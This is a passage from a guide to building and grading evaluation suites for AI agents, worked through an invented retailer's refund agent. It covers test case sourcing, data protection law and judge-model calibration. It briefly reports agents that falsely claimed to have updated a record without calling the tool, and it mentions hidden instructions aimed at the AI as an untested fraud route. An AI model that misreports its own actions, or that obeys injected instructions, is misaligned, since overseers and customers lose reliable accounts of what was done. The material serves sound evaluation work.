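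Refund cases are much shorter. Suppose the invented retailer wants 130 expert cases, and that writing, solving and comparing take 2.5 hours of staff time per draft. If 71% of drafts survive, as in JobBench, it needs about 183 drafts, which would take roughly 458 hours and cost about $18,300 at $40 an hour. Using the costs in the retailer's coverage table, an agent that failed on 5% of each kind of request would cost it more than twice that amount every month.

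Buying finished work can be cheaper than commissioning new cases. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old project that had earned them about $600. But Brand and Burnham wonder whether poorly paid contributors have enough reason to make their tasks realistic.

### Drafts written by language models

Using a language model to write the first draft reduces the cost further. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried removing experts altogether. They had three models write practical exams, each with an answer key and a marking program, for 149 work tasks such as preparing a budget. Automatic checks accepted 83% of the exams from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% from o3. These are 2025 models, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had developed the process using Claude, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model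 now.

An exam could pass the checks and still be invalid. The model that wrote each exam also judged whether it made sense, and a marking program can award full marks to a wrong answer key written by the same model. One rejected exam was meant to test whether candidates could correct errors, but it required them to report whether their own program had passed its tests. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler could not rule out similar faults in the exams they kept, and say that considerable validation work remains.

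Models may also do better on exams they wrote themselves. On the 13 tasks where all three models produced a valid exam, o3 scored 43 on its own exams, while Claude scored 26 and Gemini 21 on those same exams. Neither Claude nor Gemini had a clear advantage on its own exams. The sample is small, but a company can avoid the problem by not drafting cases with a model it plans to test.

In JobBench, experts sketch the tasks, AI expands them and humans review them. This way of working is better supported, since the experts choose the situation and can reject the result. But Li and colleagues did not compare their tasks with ones that experts had written unaided, so we don't know whether the AI's help made them less realistic. Reviewers may also accept a plausible draft that they would not have written. Having a second expert solve the case without seeing the draft answer guards against this.

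The invented retailer could run the missing comparison itself. Its specialists would write 30 fraud cases from memory, and a model would expand another 30 of their one-paragraph sketches into full cases. Other specialists would then solve and mark all 60 without knowing which ones the model had drafted. If they rejected about as many of each kind, and the agent failed in similar ways on both, the retailer would have some reason to let the model draft the rest.

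## Turning live cases into test cases

The rest of the suite comes from the organisation's own records. If experts write 130 of the invented retailer's 300 cases, the other 170 must be live cases, perhaps 100 routine requests, 60 disputes and 10 with signs of fraud. Real requests are vague and cluttered in ways that expert-written cases tend not to be. To make a test from an old ticket, staff have to choose the ticket, rebuild what the agent could see at the time, remove details that identify the customer and decide what the agent should have done.

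### Sampling the records

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares five ways to choose records. The table applies them to the refund agent.

| Method | What the retailer would read | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any conversations | A small batch can miss rare problems |
| Clustering | A few conversations from each group of similar ones | The groups depend on how the software measures similarity |
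| Extreme values | The longest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | A long conversation may be perfectly good |
| Classification | Conversations that a model flags as likely failures | It favours problems the model already knows how to find |
| Feedback | Conversations that led to complaints | It misses problems nobody reported |

Husain and Shankar, who teach AI evaluation, advise exploring widely at first and relying more on warning signs later. They would keep some random records in every batch, because the warning signs only point to problems somebody has already thought of. (One education company later stopped using random samples, for reasons that belong with grading.)

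The retailer should note how it found each record. Suppose it reads 60 random conversations and 40 in which the agent called the refund tool twice, and finds 12 double payments, all among the 40. If 500 of the month's 40,000 conversations contain two refund calls, and 30% of those are double payments, the agent makes about 150 double payments a month, or fewer than one in 250 conversations. The rate among the 100 conversations the retailer read is much higher, at 12%, because it picked 40 of them for their repeated refund calls. Because it read only 40 such conversations, the true monthly number could easily be 80 or 220.

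### Naming the failures and choosing cases

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025), also by Husain and Shankar, describes how to read the records. Someone who knows the work reads each transcript and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. Beginners should focus on the first failure, because later ones often follow from it. For example, the refund agent might mistake the dispatch date for the delivery date, conclude that a return is late, refuse it, and then argue with the customer. The useful note is "used the wrong date", since using the right one would probably have prevented the argument.

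The reader then groups similar notes into categories and counts them. Husain and Shankar recommend annotating at least 30 transcripts by hand before taking suggestions from a model. The model can then search the remaining transcripts for similar failures, which the reader accepts or rejects. They suggest collecting about 100 varied transcripts and reading until more transcripts neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the categories.

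A model can also propose the categories, but it may merge problems that should stay separate. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who complain about "lag". A model might group these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would not learn that slow replies were a common problem. Similarly, a "payment errors" category could combine refunds paid twice with refunds sent to the wrong card, which have different causes.

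These categories help the retailer choose its cases. Anthropic recommends turning failures from the bug tracker and support queue into cases, starting with those that affect users most. But the current agent would score close to zero on a suite made only of its own failures, and almost any replacement would look like an improvement. The random draw of routine cases avoids this by including requests the agent handled well, so the failure categories are mainly useful for filling gaps among the disputes.

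### Rebuilding what the agent knew

Suppose a customer wrote on 3 May that a $90 toaster had never arrived. On 6 May the courier sent a photo of the customer accepting the parcel, and a staff member added the note "refund refused, see photo". If the retailer copied the current record into a test case, the agent could read the answer in the note. The test case should contain the order record, the customer's history and the policy as they stood on 3 May.

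Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, builds its cases this way. Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, describes the tests for an agent that looks for the causes of outages. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Each case contains the true cause, which the agent never sees, and a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred, such as where to find the memory measurements and error logs.

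Datadog's early snapshots contained only the signals connected to the true cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team then widened the snapshots to include components that were unrelated to the fault but belonged to the same team or platform, or had similar names. The team had to discard many old cases because data had expired, and the number of cases fell by 35%. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, but the added components may not explain the whole fall because the set of cases also changed. Barton reports that the new results predict how the agent behaves in use, but gives no figures for this.

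A realistic snapshot for the refund agent would contain all twelve of the customer's orders, including an earlier toaster that did arrive, and the whole returns policy rather than only the relevant clause.

### When tools, data or rules have changed

Datadog first tried rerunning old investigations on its live systems. This failed because the systems kept changing and the underlying data expired. A retailer would meet several versions of the same problem:

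- **Deleted data.** The courier may keep its drivers' location records for only 90 days. A dispute that turned on those records is then impossible to rebuild.
- **Missing replies.** A stored transcript contains replies only to the questions the old agent asked. If a new agent asks the courier for a signature, and the old agent never did, there is no saved reply to give it.
- **Changed tools.** The refund tool may now require a reason code that did not exist in May, so the old tool calls no longer work.
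- **Changed rules.** If the return period has gone from 30 days to 14, a refund on day 20 was right then and is wrong now.

A copy of the database works better than a list of saved replies because the harness can run new queries on it. The customer's later messages also depended on what the old agent said, so the harness usually needs a simulated customer given the same facts. A language model could also generate the missing tool replies, but it might invent a signature that contradicts the rest of the record. Discarding a case is safer if the right answer depends on information that no longer exists. The retailer should count the cases it discards, since old and complicated disputes are the most likely to be among them.

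If the policy has changed since May, the retailer can keep the May policy in the case to test whether the agent follows the policy it is given. Alternatively, it can insert the current policy and decide the correct answer again, to test the agent on the work it does now.

Live cases take less work to turn into test cases if teams record them with that use in mind. At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, the automation company Zapier advised teams to record runs in a form they can replay. That means saving every tool call, reply and error in the format the live system uses, along with the version of the policy in force at the time.

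Some teams use their records only to decide what kinds of case to build. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* describes a benchmark that covers six business areas, chosen from the most common uses among the company's 3.7 million customers. Zapier first built the benchmark to choose models for its own products. Each test uses a constructed setting with an inbox, a calendar and customer records that include similarly named contacts and inconsistent formats. A constructed setting never expires, and code can check its final state exactly, but it contains only the kinds of mess that its designers thought to include.

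### Reusing customer records lawfully

Before anyone reads its records, an organisation needs to know that it may use them for testing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two relevant limits. Under purpose limitation, an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected the data for, or compatible ones. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require.

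The Court of Justice of the European Union applied both limits to a test database in *Case C-77/21* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customer records into a new database to run tests and correct errors. The court ruled that purpose limitation allows such a copy if testing is compatible with the company's original purpose for collecting the data. But storage limitation forbids keeping the copy longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi had kept its copy for almost a year and a half without a purpose, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The Hungarian regulator found that this had directly allowed a data breach and fined the company 100 million forints.

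The ruling gives limited support to a company that wants to test on real records. Digi was fixing a fault in a service its customers were using, which is closely linked to the reason it held their data. Testing a new AI agent may be less clearly linked to the reason a company holds its customers' data. An evaluation suite is also meant to be rerun for years, which is hard to reconcile with storage limitation if customers remain identifiable.

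Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* explains that an organisation judges whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose by considering factors such as the link between the two, the context in which it collected the data and how sensitive the data are. It also considers the possible consequences for customers and safeguards such as encryption. If it originally relied on customers' consent, it will generally have to ask again before using the data for a new purpose.

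UK law now differs because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists conditions under which a new use counts as compatible with the original purpose. Kennedys notes that this reduces the need for a case-by-case assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, links to detailed guidance on reuse from its *Data protection principles* page. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) advises businesses to specify their purposes more tightly and document their compatibility assessments. A retailer could write "testing and improving customer service, including automated service" into its privacy notice, so that customers know this from the start.

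### Removing personal data

Under the GDPR, a customer record with the name replaced by a code is still personal data if someone could reasonably link it back to the customer. A refund request can identify its sender through the order number, the address label in a photograph, or a remark such as "I was in hospital that week". One check is to give a colleague the finished case and the live database, and see whether they can find the customer.

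The replacements have to preserve whatever the decision depends on. If the retailer shifts the delivery date by 40 days, it must shift the return date and the policy's start date by the same amount, or a valid return may become a late one. If the sign of fraud is that two accounts share an address, they must share the invented address too. Someone should then solve the case again to check that the answer is still the same.

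Leaving out every record with personal data would be simpler but distort the suite. Fraud checks often involve identity documents and payment histories, so the suite would lose most of the retailer's real fraud cases.

Writing new cases avoids the problem. *Tendem* (2026), which evaluates a service combining AI with human workers, took common job types from three freelance marketplaces and commissioned practitioners to write new tasks without personal data. The tasks have roughly the same mix of work as the marketplaces, but they exclude medical and legal advice, so they don't test the regulated work in which customer records are most sensitive.

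### Settling the right answer

The easiest reference answer to use is the staff's original decision, but staff make mistakes. If they decided 8% of disputed requests wrongly, an agent that decided every request correctly would score only 92% against their decisions, while one that copied the staff's decisions, mistakes included, would score 100%.

The hiring tasks in AlphaEval, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, show how hard such scores are to interpret. In one task, an agent reads 24 CVs for an internship, chooses six people to interview, and is scored on how well its list matches the company's real shortlist. If that shortlist also had six names, choosing at random would score 25 out of 100 on average. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent product averaged only 38.91 across the hiring tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement of qualities such as leadership potential,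 and report that agents scored two to three times higher where the criteria were measurable. But another recruiter given the same CVs might not have reproduced the shortlist either. Unless that is tested, a low score could reflect either bad choices or reasonable disagreement.

An organisation also sees only the consequences of the option it chose. When the retailer refuses a refund, it rarely finds out whether the customer was honest. Suppose staff pay 100 of a month's 400 suspicious requests and later discover that five of the 100 were fraudulent, but learn nothing about the 300 they refused. Test cases built only from requests with known outcomes would cover just the 100 that looked safest, and an agent that paid every one of them would score 95%. To learn about the refused requests, the retailer could thoroughly investigate a random sample of them, for instance by asking the courier for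 its location records.

Complaints are an even more selective source of cases. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a month and wrongly pays another 1,000. If a fifth of the refused customers complain and none of the paid ones do, the retailer receives 200 complaints, all about refusals. An agent would score higher on cases based on these complaints if it paid more often.

It is better for two specialists to settle each case independently, as they would for an expert case, using the rebuilt record and without seeing what staff decided. They should judge the decision by the evidence available at the time. In the toaster dispute, the right action on 3 May was to ask the courier for proof of delivery. An agent that refused immediately would have matched the eventual outcome only by luck, and it would also refuse honest customers without checking.

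Datadog uses its own agent to help determine the correct answer for each case. When a customer comments on an investigation, the agent turns a vague remark such as "it was slow" into a precise statement about one service, and proposes a chain of causes for a person to check. Barton reports that this cut the time needed to validate each case by more than 95% in a week. As the team grew more confident, it reduced human review, and it now flags cases with low confidence scores for review. Because the agent under test helps write the correct answers, a cause it tends to overlook could be missing from both its investigation and the answer. Customer feedback gives some protection against this. Barton also mentions studies that compared the results with human judgements, but does not report how often they agreed.

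The last step is to run a reference answer through the finished case. With live cases, this also reveals gaps in the rebuilt record. If the reference answer relies on a courier's photograph that is missing from the snapshot, the run will fail. The retailer should also run a decision that its specialists judged wrong, such as an immediate refusal in the toaster case, and check that the graders reject it.

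### How AlphaEval and UpBench made cases from real work

Lu and colleagues built AlphaEval's 94 cases, released in April 2026, by spending about a month with each of seven companies and meeting them at least weekly. The companies began by demonstrating their work, which was often more complicated than they had said. One company said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. In fact, the agent had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields on a form and check the result against several constraints.

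The researchers and the company then agreed on a part of the work that could stand alone as a test, and the company's experts supplied or checked the reference answers. Each case went into a standard package containing the request, the input files, the settings and a grading program. Three or four rounds of revision followed. Lu and colleagues kept requests as vague as they had been in real use, because removing every ambiguity would have removed much of the difficulty. Some companies raised their standards during the project as the agents improved, so the criteria had to change too.

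Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 64.41. Its scores ranged from 35.91 in hiring to 83.35 in procurement. The overall score stayed within about two points across three repeated runs.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, excluded vague requests, so "kettle broken, want my money back" would not have become a case. The researchers work for Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers, and took their cases from 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for. They used only fixed-price jobs with a single deliverable. Experienced freelancers then checked whether each post and its attachments contained everything needed to do the work without substantial follow-up questions, and whether the material identified any person or company. A second expert verified the jobs that qualified.

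For each job, the freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria and marked each as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completed a job only if its work met every critical and important criterion. People graded the work and gave agents feedback on failed jobs before a second attempt.

| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback and a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
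| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These 2025 models had only basic tools and no web access, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The gain from feedback is also uncertain, because Yi and colleagues did not test how many jobs the agents would have completed on a second attempt without it. Upwork earns its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that people improve AI's work.

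The client's payment proves that the job was real and that one piece of work was acceptable, but not what else the client would have accepted, so the freelancers had to write new criteria. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that work can meet these criteria without satisfying a client, who may also care about taste, polish and communication. They also chose jobs that were practical to test, so 39.8% is not an estimate of the share of all Upwork jobs that the agent could do.

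### Weighting results by traffic

The invented retailer's suite does not match its traffic either, because it has 100 cases of each kind. Suppose the refund agent gets these results:

| Kind of request | Pass rate | Share of traffic | Failures per month | Cost per failure | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | 1,800 | $10 | $18,000 |
| Disputed | 70% | 9% | 1,080 | $60 | $64,800 |
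| Signs of fraud | 60% | 1% | 160 | $500 | $80,000 |

The plain average is (95 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 75%. To match real traffic, the retailer multiplies each pass rate by that kind's share of requests:

0.90 × 95% + 0.09 × 70% + 0.01 × 60% = 92.4%

The weighted figure estimates how often the agent will handle a customer's request correctly. It implies about 3,040 failures a month, which helps the retailer plan how many staff it needs to correct them. Replaying recent conversations is another way to forecast failures. The plain average measures how well the agent does if each kind of request matters equally. It is useful for tracking progress across all three kinds, but no customer base has that mix, so the retailer should not quote 75% as its success rate.

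Neither average shows where improvement would save the most money. Raising the pass rate on routine requests from 95% to 96% would lift the weighted average by 0.9 points and save $3,600 a month. Raising it on suspicious requests from 60% to 80% would lift the weighted average by only 0.2 points but save $40,000 a month, so a team judged by that average alone would focus on routine requests and miss the larger saving.

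The weighted figure also depends on the mix of traffic. If disputes rose to 20% of requests in December and routine ones fell to 79%, it would drop to about 89.7% even if the agent didn't change. Its accuracy also depends on how well the test cases represent real requests. The routine cases are a random sample of real requests, so their pass rate should be fairly close to the rate in live traffic. Experts wrote most of the fraud cases, which may be harder or easier than real fraud. An error in the fraud pass rate would barely affect the 92.4%, but it could change the estimated cost of fraud by tens of thousands of dollars.

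Published benchmarks involve the same choice. AlphaEval's overall score gives its six fields equal weight. The best system scores 64.4 this way, but would score about 66.8 if each case counted equally and about 71.5 if each field were weighted by the estimated cost of having people do the work. Hiring makes up a sixth of the published score but only about 1% of that cost. Weighting by cost also reverses the order of two other systems, but their values differ by only about 3%. The cost estimates are too rough to support such a small difference, since experts adjusted the initial estimates of working hours by factors of 0.33 to 1.54.

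### Failures that are not in the records

Bousetouane (2026) objects in *Human-on-the-Bridge* that evaluation based on logs is reactive. Logs record past events, which may include too few rare but critical failures and may not cover situations that have yet to occur.

The objection applies strongly to fraud. The retailer's records from before the agent's release contain tricks that people tried on human staff. They will contain no messages with hidden instructions to the AI, because hiding one would have been pointless then. The retailer's records also don't show how the agent would handle tasks it was not allowed to do. If staff have always handled refunds above $100, no transcript shows how the agent would deal with a $400 claim.

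Expert cases can fill these gaps because an investigator can write up a trick before any customer tries it. When a random sample turns up few problems, Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, similarly recommend writing requests that deliberately test the system's rules. Datadog sometimes creates cases for abilities its agent does not have yet. The retailer could also change one fact in a live case, such as raising the toaster's price from $90 to $400, to test a new situation while keeping the customer's real wording.

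Bousetouane tested agents in finance, healthcare and programming with scenarios that experts designed to provoke failures. Some agents claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that updates it. This fault is serious, but reviewers could also find it in ordinary logs, because the transcript would contain the claim without a matching tool call. The result is therefore weak evidence that expert-written cases expose faults that can't be found in logs. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which develops the testing software used in the study.

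Experts cannot say how often a fraud they have imagined will occur, so the retailer can search its records each month for every trick they have described. When it finds one, it can add the real request to the suite and start counting how often the trick occurs.

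## Grading the answers

Each finished case has a reference answer and criteria for success. The harness can use code, a judge model or a person to decide whether a run met the criteria, and each can verify different things.

| Grader | What it can verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Anything with an exact record, such as the amount of a refund or the order of two tool calls | It can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form |
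| Judge model | The meaning of text, such as whether a message explains a refusal | Its verdicts can vary between calls, and it has biases |
| Human expert | Matters of judgement, such as whether an unusual exception was reasonable | Experts are slow and expensive, and sometimes disagree |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, with judge models where code can't do the job, and with people mainly to check the other graders. The invented retailer can apply this rule to each criterion separately. Code should check any criterion that a record can settle. If a criterion requires reading the text, a judge model can grade it, provided its verdicts match those of experts on a sample. If they don't, a person has to grade that criterion.

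### A complete grader for one refund

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer bought two lamps for $45 each and writes, "one of the lamps is smashed, want my money back." The agent should check the customer's identity and refund $45 to the card they paid with. The grader has five parts, and a run must satisfy all of them to pass.

| Check | Grader | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Code | The order ends with one refund of $45 to the original card, and no other order has changed |
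| Amount limit | Code | No call to the refund tool asks for more than $45, even if the call fails |
| Identity | Code | A successful identity check comes before the first call to the refund tool |
| Explanation | Judge model | The closing message tells the customer that $45 will go back to the card they paid with |
| Accuracy | Judge model | Everything the agent says about refund rules agrees with the returns policy |

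The amount limit catches failed attempts to pay the wrong amount, which the database check misses. If the agent asked for $90, got an error and then paid $45, the database would look right, but the same mistake might go through on another day.

Each rubric criterion covers one thing and names the facts to look for. A criterion such as "the agent communicated well" would leave the judge to decide what that means, and Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. The judge also needs a copy of the policy, or it can't tell a real rule from an invented one. Anthropic suggests marking each aspect of an answer in a separate call and letting the judge reply "Unknown" when it lacks information. The retailer should send those cases to a person instead of counting them as passes.

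### Grading the result or the steps

Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. In the lamp case, the agent might read the policy before or after the order record, and a grader that required one sequence would fail good runs.

Grading the result can also go wrong if the grader accepts only the result its designers had in mind. In a τ²-bench problem about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. A real airline might object, since it would bear the cost. If the refund agent did something similar, the head of refunds should read the transcript and decide whether to change the grader to accept the new result or close the loophole in the policy.

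An agent's steps matter when they protect someone or when a rule forbids them. An agent that pays the right customer without checking their identity gets the right result, but it would also pay an impostor. An agent that looks through another customer's orders may leave no trace in the final database. Code can find both faults in the transcript by checking only the conditions that matter, such as whether an identity check came before any payment, without prescribing the other steps.

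### Partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for cases with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is closer to working than one that fails immediately, and engineers need to see the difference.

Partial credit can hide useless answers, though, if it is the headline figure. Suppose one agent passes all five checks in 80 of 100 runs and none in the other 20. Another passes four checks in every run but always sends the money to the wrong card. Both pass 80% of the checks, but the first agent resolves 80 requests and the second resolves none. The retailer should base its release decision on the share of runs that pass every check, and use the separate checks to find out what to fix.

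### Calibrating a judge model

Before relying on a judge model, the retailer has to find out how often it is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Experts mark a sample of the agent's real answers against the rubric, working independently and then settling their differences. The sample needs plenty of bad answers as well as good ones.
2. The judge marks the same answers without seeing the experts' verdicts.
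3. Someone reads every disagreement. The judge may have made a mistake, or the experts may have applied a rule that nobody wrote down.
4. The team revises the rubric and runs the judge again. For example, if the judge failed messages that said "your Visa" instead of "the card you paid with", the rubric can say that any wording that identifies the card is enough.
5. Experts and the judge mark a separate sample that played no part in the revisions. The judge's errors on this sample are its final error rates.

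The last step needs new answers because the judge's error rates would look too low on the old ones, which the team used to fit the rubric.

Two figures describe the judge's errors: sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and specificity, the share of bad answers it fails. Suppose the retailer's final sample has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge passes 95 of the good and fails 60 of the bad. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60. If 70% of the agent's answers are good, this judge will agree with the experts 84.5% of the time, even though it passes 40% of bad answers.

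Published results also show that simple agreement makes judge models look better than they are. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three public benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, agreement with human verdicts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Consistent judges can still be biased, as two of the models almost always repeated their own verdicts yet strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A judge's results on a public benchmark are also a poor guide to how it will do on other material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on another benchmark.

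### Correcting the reported pass rate

Once the retailer knows the two error rates, it can correct the judge's pass rate. The judge passes most good answers and some bad ones, so:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models used as judges.

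Suppose the retailer's judge marks 1,000 closing messages and passes 785, or 78.5%. The true rate is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385 / 0.55, which is 70%. At that rate, the judge would pass 665 of the 700 good messages and 120 of the 300 bad ones, which matches the total of 785.

This judge overstates an agent's pass rate when the true rate is below about 89% and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate rose from 70% to 80%, the reported rate would rise only from 78.5% to 84%.

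The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. An ordinary 95% interval around the reported rate runs from 76% to 81% and misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for the limited number of expert marks, runs from about 61% to 80%. Having the judge mark more messages would narrow this interval only slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 expert-marked answers.

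The retailer would have done better to skip the judge and have experts mark 200 randomly chosen messages, which would have given an interval of about 64% to 76%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the correction is more precise than the same number of expert marks. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. A weaker judge can still save work if the retailer reuses the judge's error rates for many later tests, provided those rates stay the same.

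*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, makes that assumption on a large scale. It used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. It estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs, then applied the correction to the rest.

### When the correction breaks down

The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the formula divides by 0.10, so a one-point error in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. For the retailer's judge, the same error changes it by 1.8 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so no correction is possible.

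Comparisons between two systems can fail even more badly, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. So when Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the corrected results put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero.

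Fiedler recommends having experts mark a sample of each model's answers, and gets better results with another method, PPI++. It starts with the experts' pass rate on the sample, then adjusts it if the judge passes a larger or smaller share of answers in the full set than in the sample. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type become biased when the share of good answers differs between the sample and the full set. PPI++ therefore suits the retailer if it sampled one agent's answers at random, and the older formula suits it if the sample has extra bad answers. With either method, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim if the judge is poor.

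### Judges that favour their own family

Error rates differ between systems partly because judge models tend to prefer answers from their own model or its relatives. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, so the judges were probably responding to style or content.

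A judge might sometimes be right about its own answer when the others are wrong, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' views. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) dealt with this problem by using criteria that code could verify. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. However, 97% of its verdicts were correct, and the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 among programs about equally hard to judge. On a test of following simple instructions, most judges showed no clear bias.

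The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open models, with no judge grading its own answers. Judges still gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Much of this may come from familiarity, because their own family's text was more predictable to the judges.

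The invented retailer should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the agents it is comparing. It should also have the judge mark each answer against a rubric instead of choosing between two answers, since Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in direct comparisons. Criteria that describe faults made the bias worse, which is a reason to write "everything the agent says agrees with the policy" instead of "the agent invents a rule". Using several judges from different families reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and their votes are not independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which accurate models tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

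### Length and tone

Evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is mixed. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. But Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some judges preferred longer answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral.

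The studies measured different things. A longer medical answer may contain more useful information, so ranking it higher is not necessarily a bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added padding to existing answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the padded answers higher, while five judge models from 2026 scored them lower. Emotional language still affected the newer judges' scores about as much as the older ones', although rewriting the answers to add it may also have made them less clear.

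Tone could matter for a refund agent, which often writes to angry customers. The retailer can test its own judge by making some marked messages longer or more apologetic, without changing the facts, and checking whether the verdicts change.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

A judge with a small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's messages has a serious fault, and a judge catches every fault but flags 1% of good messages too. Out of 10,000 messages, it will flag 10 real faults and about 100 good messages.

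*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose lesson planners, chatbots and writing tools serve millions of teachers. The company has 21 automated evaluators, each a judge model with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Analysts use their flags to decide whether the product needs changing. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

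Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. The pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day after a supplier upgraded a judge model. The team had to investigate before concluding that the product had not changed.

MagicSchool made three changes:

- **Repeated verdicts.** Most evaluators now call the judge several times, up to five, and raise a flag only if every call returns a fail. They stop at the first pass, which keeps the cost down.
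- **A judge model for each evaluator.** For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on checks of structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the evaluator, a failure now has to be unambiguous, affect most of the answer, or show in the answer as a whole instead of in one item on a checklist.

The rubric for excessive praise shows how much wording can matter. It used to fail an answer for three phrases of praise close together, even if the answer also gave the student specific corrections. The new version fails an answer only if there are at least five, and the praise is obviously excessive and crowds out the teaching.

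The team tested the changes on 2,482 invented edge cases, with ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 570 answers with deliberately severe failures. On the edge cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Reviewers judged 24 of the original flags real (0.6%) and 43 of the new ones (48.9%). The new evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures, while some of the old ones had missed up to a quarter of theirs.

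Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause of the improvement. Repeating the judge calls helped less than one might expect. If a judge wrongly failed 10% of good answers at random, all three calls would fail only 0.1% of them. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one call to three cut flags by about 40%, which suggests that a judge often repeats its mistakes. Requiring every call to agree also makes real failures easier to miss, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for live moderation. It would also be unsuitable for a check that stops the refund agent from paying a fraudster.

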